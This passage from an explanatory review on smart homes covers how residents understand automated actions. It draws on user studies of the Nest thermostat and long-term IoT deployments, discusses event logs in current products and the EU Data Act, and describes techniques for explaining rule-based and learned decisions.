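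Dey and Newberger evaluated the design with programmers and interface designers, and used it to extend three common context-aware applications. These tests help show whether people can build intelligible systems this way, but not whether residents then understand their homes better.

The design exposed the application's current state but did not explain its history, so at 18:30 it would not show the woman that the house had been empty or that electricity had been cheap earlier. She could change a value in a rule but could not add a new rule while the system was running. The design initially handled only rules, though a later extension, the Intelligibility Toolkit, covered several kinds of learned model.

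### What survives now that models infer more

Bellotti and Edwards's claim about what machines can infer has aged worst. They wrote that systems were "destined to fail" if they combined simple data with "overly-intelligent machine interpretations" of it. Language models now make such interpretations routinely, as Google's assistant does when it infers which kitchen someone means. The jogger is no longer a hard case either, because a model could use the run in her calendar and the raised heart rate on her watch to cool the room before she reached the dial.

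Better inference still needs the relevant data. Mutlu, who teaches interaction design, told students in 2026 that designers must "design for interpretation", and gave the example of a blood glucose reading of 180 mg/dL, which means different things after a large meal, during fasting and during hard exercise. A model can choose the right meaning if it has a record of the meal. But if the woman dropped the jumper into the drum that morning, meaning to take it out before the wash, nothing in the house has recorded her intention, and a more capable model with the same data would also be guessing.

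The two residents at the thermostat pose a different kind of problem, which more data doesn't solve. This part of the 2001 argument therefore never depended on software being weak. A model might accurately establish that one resident wants 19 degrees and the other 22, but the data doesn't contain a correct temperature. Somebody has to decide whose wish prevails or find a compromise, and the people who have to live with the result have the best claim to do it.

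The case for intelligibility has become stronger. A person can understand a thermostat's whole rule, but when a model draws on a calendar, a camera, last month's habits and general knowledge about laundry, she has little chance of guessing which of them affected its decision.

Language models also change the complaint about components. In many agents built on them, the same model interprets the readings and picks the command, so the old division between the application and its inferences has largely gone. But the interpreter in the component design produced a labelled result, such as "nobody home", which a programmer could store and a resident could look up. A model may go from a page of readings to a command without producing a labelled result, unless the designer has the software record one. The designer also can't simply wrap the model in a Situation. A Situation can list the values that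 a person may change because a programmer wrote them into a rule, but no one wrote a rule for how sure the model must be before it starts the washing machine.

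## What have people found when living with homes that act by themselves?

Bellotti and Edwards reasoned about what people would need from a home that acts by itself, but checking that reasoning requires someone to live in one. Michael Mozer, an American computer scientist, did so in his own home, the Adaptive House. He installed systems that adapted to the occupants, ran them for several months, and published his lessons in 2005.

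One of Mozer's lessons, as reported in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (Yang and Newman, 2013), was that designers must make such a home "educate" its occupants about how it works, so that they can act sensibly when part or all of it fails. Suppose a motion detector dies and the bathroom light keeps going out. Someone who doesn't know that the light depends on the detector may start by changing the bulb instead of replacing the detector or turning the automation off.

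Mozer knew his house better than most customers will know theirs. If he still thought that occupants need teaching, people who buy a system in a shop presumably need it more. But one expert's house can't show how much teaching other people need, or whether they would put up with it.

### The first Nest thermostat

The Nest, the first mass-market thermostat in the United States with machine learning, went on sale in October 2011. It cost $249, when a standard programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40. Yang and Newman recorded in detail what its early owners experienced. Current Nest thermostats differ from that first version in many ways.

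Two features acted without being asked. Auto-Schedule built a first schedule after about a week, based on the temperature changes people had made, and then kept adjusting it. When a motion sensor in the wall unit detected no movement for about two hours, Auto-Away changed the temperature to a level the user had chosen for an empty home.

Between February and September 2012, the researchers interviewed 23 people in 19 households, nearly all by phone and for 45 minutes on average. In ten of the households, one person also kept a diary for three weeks, noting comings and goings, changes to the thermostat and reactions to it. Once a week, the diarists uploaded screenshots of the thermostat's schedule and its Energy History, a log of when the heating or cooling had run. Eight of the ten households had owned the thermostat for less than three weeks when the diary began, so the diaries mostly show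 early use.

Most participants liked the Nest, largely because it was much better than their old thermostat. One woman had found her old one so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors, even in summer, to avoid touching it. The Nest let her check and change the temperature from her phone. The features that acted by themselves were much less popular.

One man said in February that his Nest thermostat worked well and seemed to understand what he found comfortable. By August he was considering uninstalling it. His pregnant daughter, who disliked hot weather, had come to visit, so the family turned the temperature down, and the software learned the change as a daily habit. He knew the thermostat was working from a wrong assumption, but he couldn't train it to make a different one, and he told the researchers, "I feel like I've lost control over it."

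The software recorded the new setting and the time, but nothing about the daughter. People who adjusted the temperature to suit changing circumstances tended to have more trouble than others. This is a problem for a product sold on its ability to adapt, since a household with a fixed daily routine could manage with a timer.

Another participant called the thermostat "arrogant" for the opposite reason, complaining that they wanted 75°F (24°C) for the evening and the Nest changed it back to something else. Adjusting how readily the software learned from changes would have helped either this participant or the household that found it too quick to learn, at the other's expense.

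### Wrong about who was home

Auto-Away sometimes treated occupied homes as empty and empty homes as occupied. One resident, a software developer who lived alone in Arizona, experienced both errors. While working at home one afternoon, he noticed the room getting warmer. At 2:10 he checked the thermostat and found that the temperature was around 80°F (27°C), because Auto-Away had treated the house as empty. He set it back to 73°F (23°C) and turned Auto-Away off.

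He still wasn't sure he had fixed the problem, so he walked past the thermostat once an hour for the next six hours to make sure it detected him. A week later he found that the air conditioning had run all day while he was out, and he regretted turning the feature off. He left it off anyway because he suspected it would go wrong again.

The opposite error, in which Auto-Away failed to switch on while everyone was out, wasted energy and was harder to notice. It happened at least once in four of the ten diary households. Two months after installing the thermostat, one diarist discovered that the feature hadn't worked for several days during the hottest week. She then set a schedule to stop the house being cooled in the daytime.

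The count of four out of ten includes any household that had the problem at least once, so it doesn't measure how often the error happened or how much energy it wasted. The figure may also be too low for the whole sample, because the other nine households didn't keep diaries or send in weekly screenshots. Unlike an overheated room, this error is easy to miss without such records, because nobody is home to feel the cold air.

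Participants came up with theories about these failures but had little evidence to test them with. One man had often pressed the thermostat to show that he was still at home. When Auto-Away stopped coming on, he wondered whether he had trained it to stop. Months later he decided instead that the device was in a bad place to detect movement. Another man deleted some temporary changes from his learned schedule, after which the software stopped learning from him. He said it was "probably my fault", but he never found out why it had happened, and the thermostat gave neither man an explanation.

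### Did the learning work?

Participants disagreed about how well the learning worked. Yang and Newman write that "more than half" of the 23 participants thought it remembered their settings well enough, but they name only nine (39 per cent). They name eight who thought it did not work well, and do not place the other six in either group. Two of the nine lived together, as did two of the eight, so the groups represent eight and seven of the 19 households.

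Many of the satisfied participants kept regular hours or steady temperatures, and were willing to correct the schedule by hand, which the phone app made easy. "Well enough" therefore describes how the software performed with their corrections.

The unsatisfied participants also did a good deal of work to keep their schedules in order. One had enjoyed playing with the dial in his first week, then found that the software had stored every change and produced a schedule that was "all over the map". He erased it and limited himself to three adjustments a day. Another man solved his problem by writing the schedule himself, which removed his family's influence on the heating. He didn't want the thermostat to learn from them because he thought they set the temperature too high or too low and forgot to change it before going out.

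Many owners couldn't tell whether they were saving energy, although that was one of their main hopes. One joked that playing with the thermostat so much might have cost him an extra $300. The clearest saving came from a participant's own decision. He saw in the Energy History that his air conditioner was running ten hours a day or more, raised the setting by one degree, and the running time dropped to six or seven hours. This wasn't a controlled comparison, and the weather may also have changed.

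The flaws of a first version may explain some of these problems. The thermostat learned only from changes to its controls, took no account of humidity, sunlight or who was visiting, and gave people no convenient way to mark a change as temporary. Yang and Newman accept these criticisms but argue that more data and better models would not solve the deeper problem, because some events are too rare to form a pattern and some routines are unstable. They are right about the daughter's visit, which no log of past behaviour could have predicted, but less convincing about Auto-Away, where a second motion sensor might have prevented some of the errors.

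### Three proposals for learning devices

Yang and Newman made three proposals, which they hoped would apply beyond thermostats.

The first is exception flagging, which lets a person mark an action as one the software should not learn from. The software still learns from ordinary behaviour, so people only have to step in for unusual cases. The father could have flagged the lower temperature as being for a visitor. If the woman in the laundry example had washed sheets every afternoon for a week because a child was ill, she could have kept that week out of the agent's estimate.

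The mechanism is simple to build, but people may not know at the time that they are doing something exceptional. The child's illness might last two days or lead to a month of extra washing. Exceptions may be easier to recognise afterwards, but then the software has to ask people to review what they did, and the researchers didn't know when or how it should ask. Google's one-tap pause for the outdoor-temperature setting on its thermostats applies a similar idea in one narrow case.

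The second proposal, incidental intelligibility, means explaining the software in small pieces while people are using it for something else. It is a modest version of the education that Mozer wanted. The Nest's owners rarely wanted to understand the learning until something went wrong, but they did turn the dial. At that moment the display could have added a line such as "This will also apply tomorrow". The father would then have learned how the software treated his change before it affected the next day's temperature.

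Constrained engagement, the most general of the three, means that people should occasionally think about the system and check what it is doing, but that designers should keep these demands small because a home may eventually have dozens of such devices. Yang and Newman thought that the Nest had got this "mostly right", with an attractive device and a log that made people curious about their energy use.

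Their own findings give a reason for doubt, because the savings depended on people paying attention, and most participants paid less attention once they had settled on a schedule. A design that depends on its owner's interest may stop working after a few months. One man's pleasure in adjusting the thermostat also filled his schedule with changes he didn't want.

The study produced the proposals but didn't test them. Skrebe and Stumpf (2017), in *An exploratory study to design constrained engagement in smart heating systems*, took up the third proposal with 14 people, only one of whom already used a smart heating control. They presented five situations involving an invented system, such as waking at 5 a.m. to warm radiators and a humming heat pump, and asked participants what they would do while sketching a possible interface with them. A 75-minute session can show what people expect from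 a heating system, but not whether they would still read its explanations the following winter.

### What changes over two years

A much longer study, *Evolving Needs in IoT Control and Accountability* (2018), followed people past the settling-in period. Timo Jakobi and colleagues equipped 12 households with do-it-yourself smart-home systems and studied for two years how the residents kept track of what the systems were doing.

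At first, the participants wanted detail and looked for it on a web-based dashboard. Later they paid attention to the system only when something was going wrong, which the researchers call management by exception. For this they preferred a phone or an ambient display, which sits in the background of a room and can be read at a glance. Their privacy needs also changed over the two years.

This fits the fading interest among the Nest's owners, and it means that a trial of a few weeks will overestimate how much information people go on using. But people may still need all the detail when something goes wrong, such as a jumper shrinking, even if they have ignored the dashboard for a year.

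Management by exception also depends on residents noticing the exception. The diarist whose air conditioner cooled an empty house for several days had no reason to check it, because the house was comfortable whenever she was home. Residents who check only when something seems wrong will notice a hot room but may miss wasted electricity unless the system alerts them. For the system to do that, someone has to decide in advance what counts as wrong.

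The researchers also found that a system's account of its actions should aim to be socially meaningful rather than technically complete, for instance by relating them to people's activities and household routines. In the laundry example, a technically complete account might list a price band, two phones away from home, a motion detector that sensed no movement and a relay that closed at 14:10. A socially meaningful account might tell the woman that the wash ran while she was out, on an afternoon when she often does laundry. She could understand this at once and object to it, perhaps because she had stopped washing on that day.

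But the friendlier account leaves out the water temperature, which ruined the jumper. To describe events in terms of people's routines, a system must also collect information about those routines, and it can get them wrong. If it reported that the wash ran while she was at work when she was actually at the doctor's, the account would be inaccurate and intrusive. It seems sensible to put the meaningful account first and keep the technical one available behind it.

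Jakobi, Ogonowski and colleagues (2017), in *The Catch(es) with Smart Home*, had reached a compatible conclusion after studying 14 households for 18 months. They recommended displays that can change as people's demands do, and more attention to household practices during setup. The two studies come from the same research group, so they don't independently confirm each other. Neither sample is large enough to estimate how common the shift is. Without a comparison group, it is also hard to tell whether people looked less because they had come to understand the system or had lost interest in it.

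### Speakers that start by themselves

A thermostat that makes a mistake does so silently, but a smart speaker often draws attention to its mistakes. Lutz and Newlands, in *Glitch Studies and Smart Speakers*, analysed written answers from an online survey of 369 smart-speaker users in the United Kingdom, where 42 per cent of households had such a device in early 2023. They sorted the puzzling behaviour that people described into four types:

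- The speaker starts talking or does something unexpected, apparently at random.
- It misinterprets what someone said.
- It has trouble with its connection.
- It violates social norms or behaves in a way that doesn't suit the situation.

The first type is closest to an unrequested action, but not identical. A speaker that starts talking in an empty kitchen may have mistaken a sound from the television for a command. In that case, it was responding to a supposed command rather than predicting what someone wanted. A resident who hears it can't tell whether the cause was a misheard command, a forgotten routine or a new feature.

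Lutz and Newlands borrow a definition of a glitch as a short-lived fault that corrects itself. This makes it hard to troubleshoot, because the speaker is behaving normally by the time someone looks into it. They argue that glitches can still be useful because they make people think about how a device works, and that they may improve people's relationship with the speaker by making it seem more like a person. The survey is good evidence that people notice and remember these four types of odd behaviour, but it relies on users' descriptions, so it can't establish what caused any particular incident.

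Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues (2026), in *Control in Context*, surveyed 43 smart-home owners and interviewed eight of them about how they choose between physical controls, a manufacturer's app and a central system such as Google Home. They moved freely among these depending on convenience, the task and how reliable each seemed. After a breakdown, some rearranged their controls or went back to operating the device directly. If a home relies on its central app for explanations, people may therefore miss them when they need them, because they may already have stopped using the app.

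### Who is missing from the samples

Yang and Newman identified a primary user in each of the 19 Nest households, generally the person who had chosen and installed the thermostat. Eighteen of these users were men. The researchers looked for women who had initiated the purchase, but had difficulty finding any. They interviewed a second resident in only four households. Their participants were mostly affluent and good with technology, and they recruited some of them by contacting people who had posted publicly about the thermostat.

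A group like this probably understands such a device better than most people do, so its confusion is quite strong evidence that the device was confusing. Its patience is weaker evidence that other people would tolerate the device, because enthusiasts who paid $249 for a thermostat may put up with problems that would make a tenant or a grandparent turn it off. Only one of the 19 households had abandoned its Nest, but a study that recruits owners will mostly find people who kept theirs.

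The people most affected by an unrequested action are often those who had no part in setting it up. Other residents in the Nest households frequently showed little interest in the advanced features and used the thermostat like the old one. Zaidi and colleagues describe earlier research that distinguishes "pilot" users, who set up the devices, from "passenger" users, who adopt them and sometimes don't understand them. These samples include few passengers and even fewer visitors. The pregnant daughter appears in the Nest study only through her father's account, so the study doesn't report what she thought of the temperature or whether she realised that her visit had changed the schedule.

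None of these studies randomly assigned some homes to act by themselves and others to wait for a command. They can therefore show what goes wrong and how people respond, but not how much more trouble an agent causes than an ordinary switch, or whether a better explanation would have prevented that trouble. Laboratory experiments can make such comparisons, but they can't reproduce what shaped events in these homes, where people lived with the systems for months while paying them only partial attention.

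### Homes with language-model assistants

Gemini for Home and Alexa+ are already in people's homes, but researchers have barely begun to study what they do there. A study of how people live with a language model's unrequested actions would have to follow an occupied home where the model operates devices by itself. The closest recent studies each lack part of this setup.

*Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (2025) tested HomeLLaMA, an assistant that turns a conversational request into a plan for the home's devices and lets the user accept it, reject it or suggest a change. Ten people used it over 25 days, and their ratings for personalisation and ease of use rose steadily as the software built up a profile of each of them. But the assistant ran on a laboratory PC, and participants spent an average of only about 46 minutes using it. Every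 exchange began with a command, so they never experienced the assistant acting without being asked.

Researchers have put a language model into real homes, but for conversation rather than for acting unasked. *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024) reports a four-week study of 15 people aged 66 to 94 who had an Amazon speaker at home. Halfway through, the researchers added an assistant powered by ChatGPT. They collected 2,552 exchanges, using a recorder that kept running for ten seconds after each one to capture the person's reaction. This would also be a good method for studying unrequested actions, provided that somebody is in the room, unlike in the laundry example, where the kitchen was empty.

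Other recent work looks at assistants that speak first. *Interacting with Alexa* (2026) is a long-term case study of one person with Down syndrome, based on Alexa's interaction logs and notes made in the home. Alexa gave reminders, for example to take medication or to put on glasses before going out. These reminders don't operate any device, so they aren't unrequested actions. In an eight-week study, Tang, Suzuki and colleagues placed Echo Dot speakers with older adults living alone, but the study was about how participants adopted the speakers and whether the speakers eased loneliness.

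For *You Can't Just Automate It* (2026), researchers toured families' homes and talked to parents and children about how they negotiate energy use. Participants used the word "smart" more broadly than the researchers did, and some applied it to appliances that couldn't connect to other devices over the internet. A survey that asks people whether their smart home has ever acted by itself would therefore count very different things together.

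The older findings can therefore only suggest what to look for. A language-model agent might have handled the daughter's visit better than the first Nest did, because the father could have flagged the exception without a special button, by telling the agent in ordinary words to keep the house cooler until she left. But he would still have had to think of telling it, and in 2012 he did not know that turning down a thermostat for a guest needed any explanation.

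## How can a home show what happened?

An event record is a stored, time-stamped list of what devices did and what triggered them. Most products record the actions better than the triggers. For example, the first Nest thermostat's log showed when the heating or cooling had run, but not why the thermostat had picked a particular temperature.

### A record of the wash

The table shows a record for the laundry example, with invented details. The last column lists what the woman couldn't work out at 18:30 without each field.

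| Field | Entry | What she couldn't work out without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Started 14:10, finished 15:50 | Whether the machine ran once or twice, and who was out at the time |
| Device | Washing machine, utility room | Which appliance acted (obvious here, less so with a cold house) |
| State before | Idle, drum full, dial at cottons 60°C | Whether the agent chose the hot programme or found it already set |
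| State after | Running, cottons 60°C | What shrank the jumper |
| Source of the command | Laundry agent, with no request from a person | Whether to change a setting, talk to her partner or change a password |
| Readings and inference | Both phones gone since 12:52, no movement since 12:55, cheap electricity until 16:00; house empty, 0.8 probability that she wants the wash | Whether a sensor was wrong or the guess about her wishes was |
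| Version | Agent software 4.2, rule last edited on 3 March | Whether the same thing could happen tomorrow |

Some of these fields become useful only when something changes. Suppose the supplier updates the agent at 17:00. If she opens the settings at 18:30, she will see the new rule and may conclude that the agent could not have started the machine. If the agent uses a language model, the record also needs the instructions and readings the model received, because running it again may produce a different command.

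The machine's state before the wash matters because somebody had left the dial at 60 degrees and the agent started whatever programme was already set. Making the agent more cautious about when to start wouldn't prevent the same damage to another jumper.

Entries also need links between them, which the Iris platform's log lacked. If each entry includes the number of the entry that triggered it, a resident can trace the chain backwards. This works when software passes one event to the next, but not when one event causes another by changing the air in a room. In the window and boiler example, the boiler's entry would point to a reading of 18.9 degrees, but nothing would link that reading to the open window.

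Even a complete record of the wash would not mention wool, which the machine has no way to identify.

### What residents ask to see

Norval and Singh (2024), in *A Room With an Overview*, ran three linked studies of what people want to know when a smart home does something odd. In the first, 126 people from an online work platform read short scenarios, most reading two of the four. In one scenario, smart windows opened on a cold night, although they were meant to open only in warm conditions. Of the 74 responses to it, 49 per cent asked why the window had opened, 49 per cent asked which data source had triggered it, and 47 per cent asked for the readings. Only 12 per cent asked when it had opened, perhaps because the scenario was already set in the middle of the night, with the reader in bed.

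People's priorities depended on the problem. When a smart door lock failed to lock, 44 per cent wanted to know how to prevent it from happening again, compared with 15 per cent when the problem was with the windows. When a voice assistant or fridge might be leaking data, over half wanted to know what information had left the home.

For the second study, the researchers held two workshops, one with five of the earlier respondents and one with six computer science students. The groups wrote 55 requirements, including that a home should record what caused each action, and who installed each update and when. They then designed screens for investigating a light bulb that flashed by itself. Both groups included a system log, although they had spent much of the discussion arguing for something friendlier.

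The third study tested a merged version of the two designs on 56 new people, who saw it as a series of pictures. In the bulb scenario, the log showed requests arriving from overseas. 66 per cent of participants correctly concluded that there had been a security breach, and most of the others suggested a technical fault. In a second scenario, a household suspected that its doorbell camera was sending advertisers information about its gardening habits, and 91 per cent worked out that the adverts were based on television viewing and online purchases. The design scored 72.1 out of 100 for usability, just above the benchmark of 71.4 for "good".

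A third of these readers therefore had the decisive entry in front of them but missed its meaning. They also had an easier task than a real resident, since they followed pictures step by step through a tidy, invented log. The samples were also fairly technical. In the first study, 45 per cent of participants claimed advanced or expert knowledge, and nobody was 60 or older. The studies give good reasons to record causes and readings, but they don't show that people could use such a record in their own homes.

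### What current products keep

Home Assistant, open-source software that people run on a computer at home, comes closest to the record in the table. Its *Activity* page describes a log that residents can filter by cause: a person, an automation, a script or a connected service. Changes with no known cause go under "Other". The log leaves out numeric sensors such as temperature and power, which change so often that they would fill it.

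The missing readings may appear in a trace, a step-by-step record of one run of an automation. According to Home Assistant's *Testing automations*, a trace shows what triggered the run, whether each condition passed, what each action did and how the automation was configured at the time. A resident can select a change in the log and open the trace of the run that caused it.

However, the software stores only the last five traces for each automation by default, and a run that stops at a failed condition counts towards that limit. If the laundry rule checked every five minutes whether to start the machine, the trace of the 14:10 start would be gone by 14:35. In the forum thread *Make traces persist longer, or make how long they last configurable*, a user describes a light coming on. The log shows which automation was responsible, but by the time anyone looks, the traces cover only the last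 five minutes, in which nothing happened. Owners can raise the limit, but only by editing the automation's code. A power cut erases all the traces since the last restart.

Home Assistant also deletes its detailed history after ten days unless the owner changes the setting. This was still the default in June, according to *Entities keep history for only 7 days* (2026).

Google keeps two histories of a home. The Activity tab in the Google Home app lists items such as camera events and network problems. Google lists filters for device, type of event and date, but none for cause. Activity from other companies' lights and appliances appears only with a paid subscription, although Google has called the tab "your home's complete history". Spoken requests go into a separate Home History. According to Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*, the company saves these requests for 18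 months by default if Home History is on and the assistant has learned to recognise the person's voice.

Amazon similarly separates the record of what customers say to Alexa from its Smart Home Device History. Amazon's *Review Your Alexa History* explains how customers can find and delete what they have said, and they can have recordings and transcripts deleted automatically after three or 18 months. TechRepublic's *How to manage your Alexa voice recordings and privacy* shows that they can also choose how long Amazon keeps the device history, delete it, or ask for a copy by email.

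Apple's log covers accessories such as door locks and alarm systems, and the company deletes entries after 30 days. Apple's *View smart home accessory activity in the Home app* warns that the log may not capture every event, for instance during a network or power outage. The absence of an entry is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened.

### Where the trail breaks

A command often passes through several companies' services, and each company records only its own part. In the laundry example, the electricity supplier might publish the price, the agent's supplier might make the decision, and the washing machine's manufacturer might deliver the command. The manufacturer's log would show a remote start at 14:10 but not that the house was empty.

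The formats that services use to report changes to each other may also have no way to record the real cause. When a device changes state, its maker can report the change and its cause to Alexa. Amazon gives makers four options for the cause: someone used the maker's app, someone operated the device by hand, someone used Alexa, or the maker's software made a routine check. None of these fits a rule or an agent's own decision. A maker whose agent has started a washing machine has to pick the nearest option, perhaps the app, even though nobody used it.

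Home Assistant also can't trace a command's cause into another system. If Google's assistant switches on a heater through Home Assistant, the log can show "Google Assistant" as the cause, but the owner must go to Google to find out what prompted the command. She may not be able to see that information if the command came from another resident's account.

### The June ovens

In the summer of 2019, owners of the June oven, a countertop oven with an internal camera and a phone app, reported that their ovens had heated up by themselves overnight. The Spoon reported this first, and The Verge then described three cases. One oven came on at about 2:30 a.m. and broiled at 400°F (204°C) for hours while its owner slept. Another started at 1:20 a.m. and baked at 425°F (218°C) for four hours and 32 minutes, burning potatoes the owner had forgotten inside. The third owner woke at 6:30 a.m. to a message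 on her phone that the oven had finished preheating. She had previously unplugged it every night because of the earlier reports.

June's explanations varied. Its chief executive, Matt Van Horn, told The Verge that customers had accidentally tapped something in the app, and one of the owners agreed he might have done so while closing his apps before bed. June's support team blamed Alexa for another preheat and told The Verge that it had worked with the Alexa team to find out what happened. Business Insider's *People are saying their smart ovens are turning on* attributed the preheats to errors in how users' devices communicated with the oven, which could mean an accidental tap or a transmission fault. According to Yune in *Some ovens randomly heated up in the night*, the company did not believe its software was to blame.

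None of these reports quotes a log. June may well have had one, since it was confident enough to name a cause, but they identify no command, user account or phone that anyone outside the company could check. The best independent evidence was footage from one owner's Nest camera, which showed when the oven lit up in the dark kitchen but not why it came on.

A log field recording the source of the command would have largely settled the matter. An entry showing a tap on a particular phone would have supported the company. If the entry had shown an Alexa request, the owner could have checked Amazon's history. If the oven had received no command, the fault would probably have been in the oven.

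A year earlier, an Echo owner reported that her speaker had recorded a private conversation and sent it to one of her contacts. Amazon reportedly went through her account's logs and agreed that this had happened (Fortune, 2018). The logs supported her complaint, but she depended on the company's engineers to read them.

### What the EU Data Act lets owners obtain

People in the European Union can use the Data Act to get such records. Since 12 September 2025, the regulation has given the user of a connected product a right to the data that its use generates. The company holding the data must provide it free, in a machine-readable format and with the details needed to interpret it. The user can also have it sent to someone else, such as a repairer. Products that reach the EU market after 12 September 2026 must let users access the data directly where this is relevant and technically feasible.

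The woman could use the Act to ask the washing machine's manufacturer for the start time, the programme and probably the water temperature. She would be less likely to get the 0.8 estimate, because the Act doesn't cover information that a company derives from the data with its own complex algorithms. She might get it under EU data protection law instead, as personal data about her.

The Act covers data that the company has or can easily get, so it doesn't help if nobody recorded the source of the command. It defines a "user" as someone who owns the product or has a contractual right to use it, which may exclude a guest or a partner. If the data concerns other people in the home, the company also needs a legal basis under data protection law before handing it over.

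### Messages or a log?

The third June owner learned from a message that her oven had just finished preheating. The man with the potatoes found out the next morning. A log would have helped both of them investigate, but only the message came in time for her to turn the oven off.

People also stop looking at logs. Abbott, Dev and colleagues, in *Kids, Cats, and Control*, sent identical sets of smart-home devices to eight households, with a tablet that showed the state of every device on one screen. Participants used the screen less over five weeks of interviews, and they wanted the option of messages about errors. The group was small and already interested in such devices, but the finding fits the longer studies, in which residents came to look only when something went wrong.

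Norval and Singh's third group divided 100 points among five kinds of feature. Notifications received the most points (24 on average) and browsing the home's details received the fewest (15), but the differences were not statistically significant.

Somebody has to decide beforehand which events should trigger a message. If every unrequested action does, a home with 70 rules could send dozens of messages a day, and its residents will soon ignore them. If the designer picks too few events, residents may not be told about the one that matters. It makes more sense to record everything and send messages only about actions that are dangerous or hard to reverse. A message at 14:10 could have let the woman cancel the wash before the water was hot.

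### The record also watches the household

The record can't account for the 14:10 start without showing when both phones left the house, so anyone who reads it will learn when the woman went out and whether her partner was with her. Home Assistant warns that a trace can contain people's names, locations and even passwords, so owners should edit it before asking for help on a public forum.

The person who runs the system usually also has the most control over the record. In Home Assistant, whoever edits the configuration file can hide a device from the log for every user, though the device's data stays in the database. A partner who set up the laundry agent could therefore follow the woman's movements and hide the agent's actions from her.

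Companies may collect more than customers expect. In a forum post, one owner, randyth (2023), warned that the device history Amazon emailed to customers included lights that people had switched by hand and actions scheduled on another company's controller. This is one user's account, but it fits Amazon's instructions to device makers to report changes to Alexa as they occur. Google uses the Home History to train its AI models, among other purposes. Apple encrypts its log so that the company can't read it, which suggests that a household can have a history without giving the supplier a copy.

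Deleting entries early protects privacy but can remove the information needed to explain what happened. Keeping entries for ten days is long enough to investigate a shrunken jumper, but not a puzzling electricity bill that arrives a month later. One compromise is to keep a basic record of what ran, when, and on whose command for a year, delete the readings about people after a few days, and let any resident save a full entry when something has gone wrong.

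### Language models as readers of logs

A language model could save residents much of the searching. Google already offers a Home Brief, a summary of what happened at home, to households that turn on Gemini's camera features.

*Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* gives some idea of how well models handle failures. The researchers used a language model to help write 50 failure scenarios, including conflicting sensor readings, automations that stop halfway and power cuts, and tested six models on 25 of them. They compared each model's commands with a list of correct ones and penalised both missing and unnecessary commands. Four of the models scored between 79 and 87 per cent on complicated everyday instructions but only 43 to 47 per cent on the failure scenarios. The other two did poorly on both.

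The researchers also let the models check the result of each action before choosing the next, and concluded that this helped with failures. But with 25 scenarios, the margins of error were mostly eight to ten points either way, larger than nearly all the differences between methods. The two sets of scores also aren't strictly comparable, because a failure may have several sensible remedies and the answer key may list only one.

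The test measured how the models responded to a failure, not whether they could identify its cause from a log. It also left out the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably do better. But a fluent summary can hide a misreading that a table of log entries would expose. If the assistant wrongly tells the woman that her partner started the wash, she should be able to tap the sentence and see the log entry, which names the agent as the source of the command.

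## How can a home explain why it acted?

Someone who asks why a machine started wants one sentence with two or three details from the record, so the software has to choose which details to include. If a trigger-action rule or a simple learned model made the decision, the software can find the relevant details by tracing the steps of that decision. A language model can write a convincing explanation without tracing those steps.

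### Eight questions about one decision

The Intelligibility Toolkit, which extends Dey's software for building context-aware applications, generates answers to eight types of question. *Design of an Intelligible Mobile Context-Aware Application*, by Lim and Dey, describes Laksa, a phone application they built with the toolkit. Laksa tells a person's contacts whether that person is free to talk and explains how it reached that conclusion. The eight questions are about values that software infers, but they can also be asked about actions.

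Suppose the laundry agent starts the machine when the drum is full, electricity is cheap, the house is empty, and a learned model gives a probability of at least 0.75 that the woman wants the laundry done.

| Question | In the laundry example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What | What did the agent do? | It started the machine at 14:10 |
| Why | Why did it do that? | All four conditions held |
| Why Not | Why didn't it leave the machine off? | One failed condition would have been enough, and none failed |
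| How To | When does it start the machine? | Whenever the four conditions hold together |
| What If | What if one phone had been at home? | The house would have counted as occupied, and the machine would have stayed off |
| Inputs | What does the decision depend on? | The drum, the price, two phones, the motion detectors and her past washes |
| Outputs | What else could it have done? | Only leave the machine off; it can't change the programme |
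| Certainty | How sure was it? | 0.8 that she wanted the wash |

She would probably ask Why first, but the answer to Outputs may be more useful, which is that the agent could only start the machine or leave it alone. It could not have chosen a cooler wash even if it had known about the jumper. Lim and Dey also added a ninth type, Description, which explains the terms, such as what counts as "empty".

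### How the toolkit gets its answers

In a rule-based home, the software checks each rule's conditions against the values at the time. To answer a Why question, it lists the conditions that were met. To answer a Why Not question, it lists the unmet conditions separately for each rule that could have produced the other outcome. To answer a What If question, it runs the same rules on values the person has changed and reports the result without operating anything.

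A decision tree is a series of tests that software learns from examples, with each result determining the next test. The tests that led to a conclusion explain why the software reached it. Laksa uses a decision tree to infer from a phone in someone's pocket whether they are walking, sitting or cycling. If someone asks why it didn't infer cycling, Laksa draws the phone's angle beside the limit the angle exceeded.

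The 0.8 estimate could come from a naive Bayes classifier, the kind of model that Laksa uses to recognise sounds. Such a model starts from how common an outcome is and adjusts the odds for each piece of evidence. Suppose the woman wants a wash on one afternoon in three, which makes the starting odds 1 to 2. A full drum is four times as common on afternoons when she wants a wash as on other afternoons, and it is three times as likely to be a Thursday. Having washed the day before is only two-thirds as common. If all three apply, the calculation is:

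odds = 1/2 × 4 × 3 × 2/3 = 4

probability = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so each piece of evidence gets a weight that the software can draw as a bar for or against. The full drum contributes +1.39, Thursday +1.10 and yesterday's wash −0.41, on top of a starting value of −0.69. The woman can see that the full drum counted most and, if she uses the drum as a laundry basket, where the model went wrong.

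The model is "naive" because it treats evidence as independent. If she always fills the drum on Thursdays, the model counts nearly the same fact twice. The bars will accurately show this inflated total, because they describe the model's calculation, not whether that calculation is sensible.

These answers are exact, but some are unreadable. Lim and Dey renamed "spectral entropy" as "pitch pureness", rescaled measurements to run from 0 to 100, and left out some technical sound features. They offered What If only for a person's overall availability, because nobody can usefully adjust the entropy of a sound. But in one of their own screens, the hidden features were among the strongest reasons for classifying a sound as music. The screen had a bar for these features but didn't name them, so the user could learn only that something else had mattered a good deal.

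### Finding the rule behind an action

The toolkit helps programmers who are building a new application. Sadeghi, Herbold and colleagues (2024), in *SmartEx*, added explanations to a system that already exists, as a separate layer on top of Home Assistant. Their software takes the action in question and the log for a set number of minutes before the request. It first collects every rule that could have produced the action, then searches backwards through the log for one that passes two tests:

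- Everything else that the rule does happened at the same time.
- The rule's conditions were true at that time.

If the laundry rule also turns on a fan in the utility room, and the fan stayed off at 14:10, the software can eliminate that rule. If no rule passes both tests, for example because someone pressed the button on the machine, the software returns nothing. The search also has to go back far enough, since the woman asks at 18:30 about something that happened 260 minutes earlier and a one-hour search would miss it.

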